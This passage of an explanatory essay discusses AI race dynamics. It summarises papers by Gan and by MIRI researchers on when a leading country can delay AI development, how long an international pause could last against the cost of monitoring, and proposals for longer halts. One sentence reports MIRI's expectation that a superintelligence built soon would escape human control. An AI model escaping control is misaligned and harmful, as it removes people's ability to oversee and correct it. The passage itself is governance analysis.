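This is lower than 40 percent as long as *p* is below one half. If the rival's risk were also 40 percent, slowing down would lower the total risk for any *p* below 1. The objection therefore holds only if the rival is both close behind and more dangerous than the leader would be if it rushed. MIRI's researchers would deny that the rival is more dangerous, since they expect almost any superintelligence built soon to escape control, whoever builds it.

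Gan's main model includes the rival only as the one-year limit on delay. Another companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a country that starts six months behind and initially gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower gains less and less from those discoveries as the gap closes, and it needs 12 months to catch up. The leader can therefore delay for a while, but not indefinitely. If the follower is racing, a monthly risk limit lowers the leader's risk but raises the world's, because it slows the leader late in development and lets the follower catch up when AI is already very capable.

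If both countries pause AI development, neither falls behind, but each has a reason to cheat. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheating country could reach the level at which development was paused, and the less time the other would have to respond. The other country would have to spend more on monitoring, until monitoring cost more than the agreement was worth. In Gan's example, the countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months. They can sustain it for 25.5 months if both also do verified safety research, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, they can't sustain it at all. These durations depend on invented values for what each country would gain and lose.

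MIRI wants a much longer halt, possibly lasting decades. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher rate the danger of losing control as high if the United States races to stay ahead, and low under an internationally coordinated halt. The ratings are their own judgments, and they admit a halt would be difficult to arrange. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Even that five-year pause is nearly twice as long as the longest one in Gan's example.
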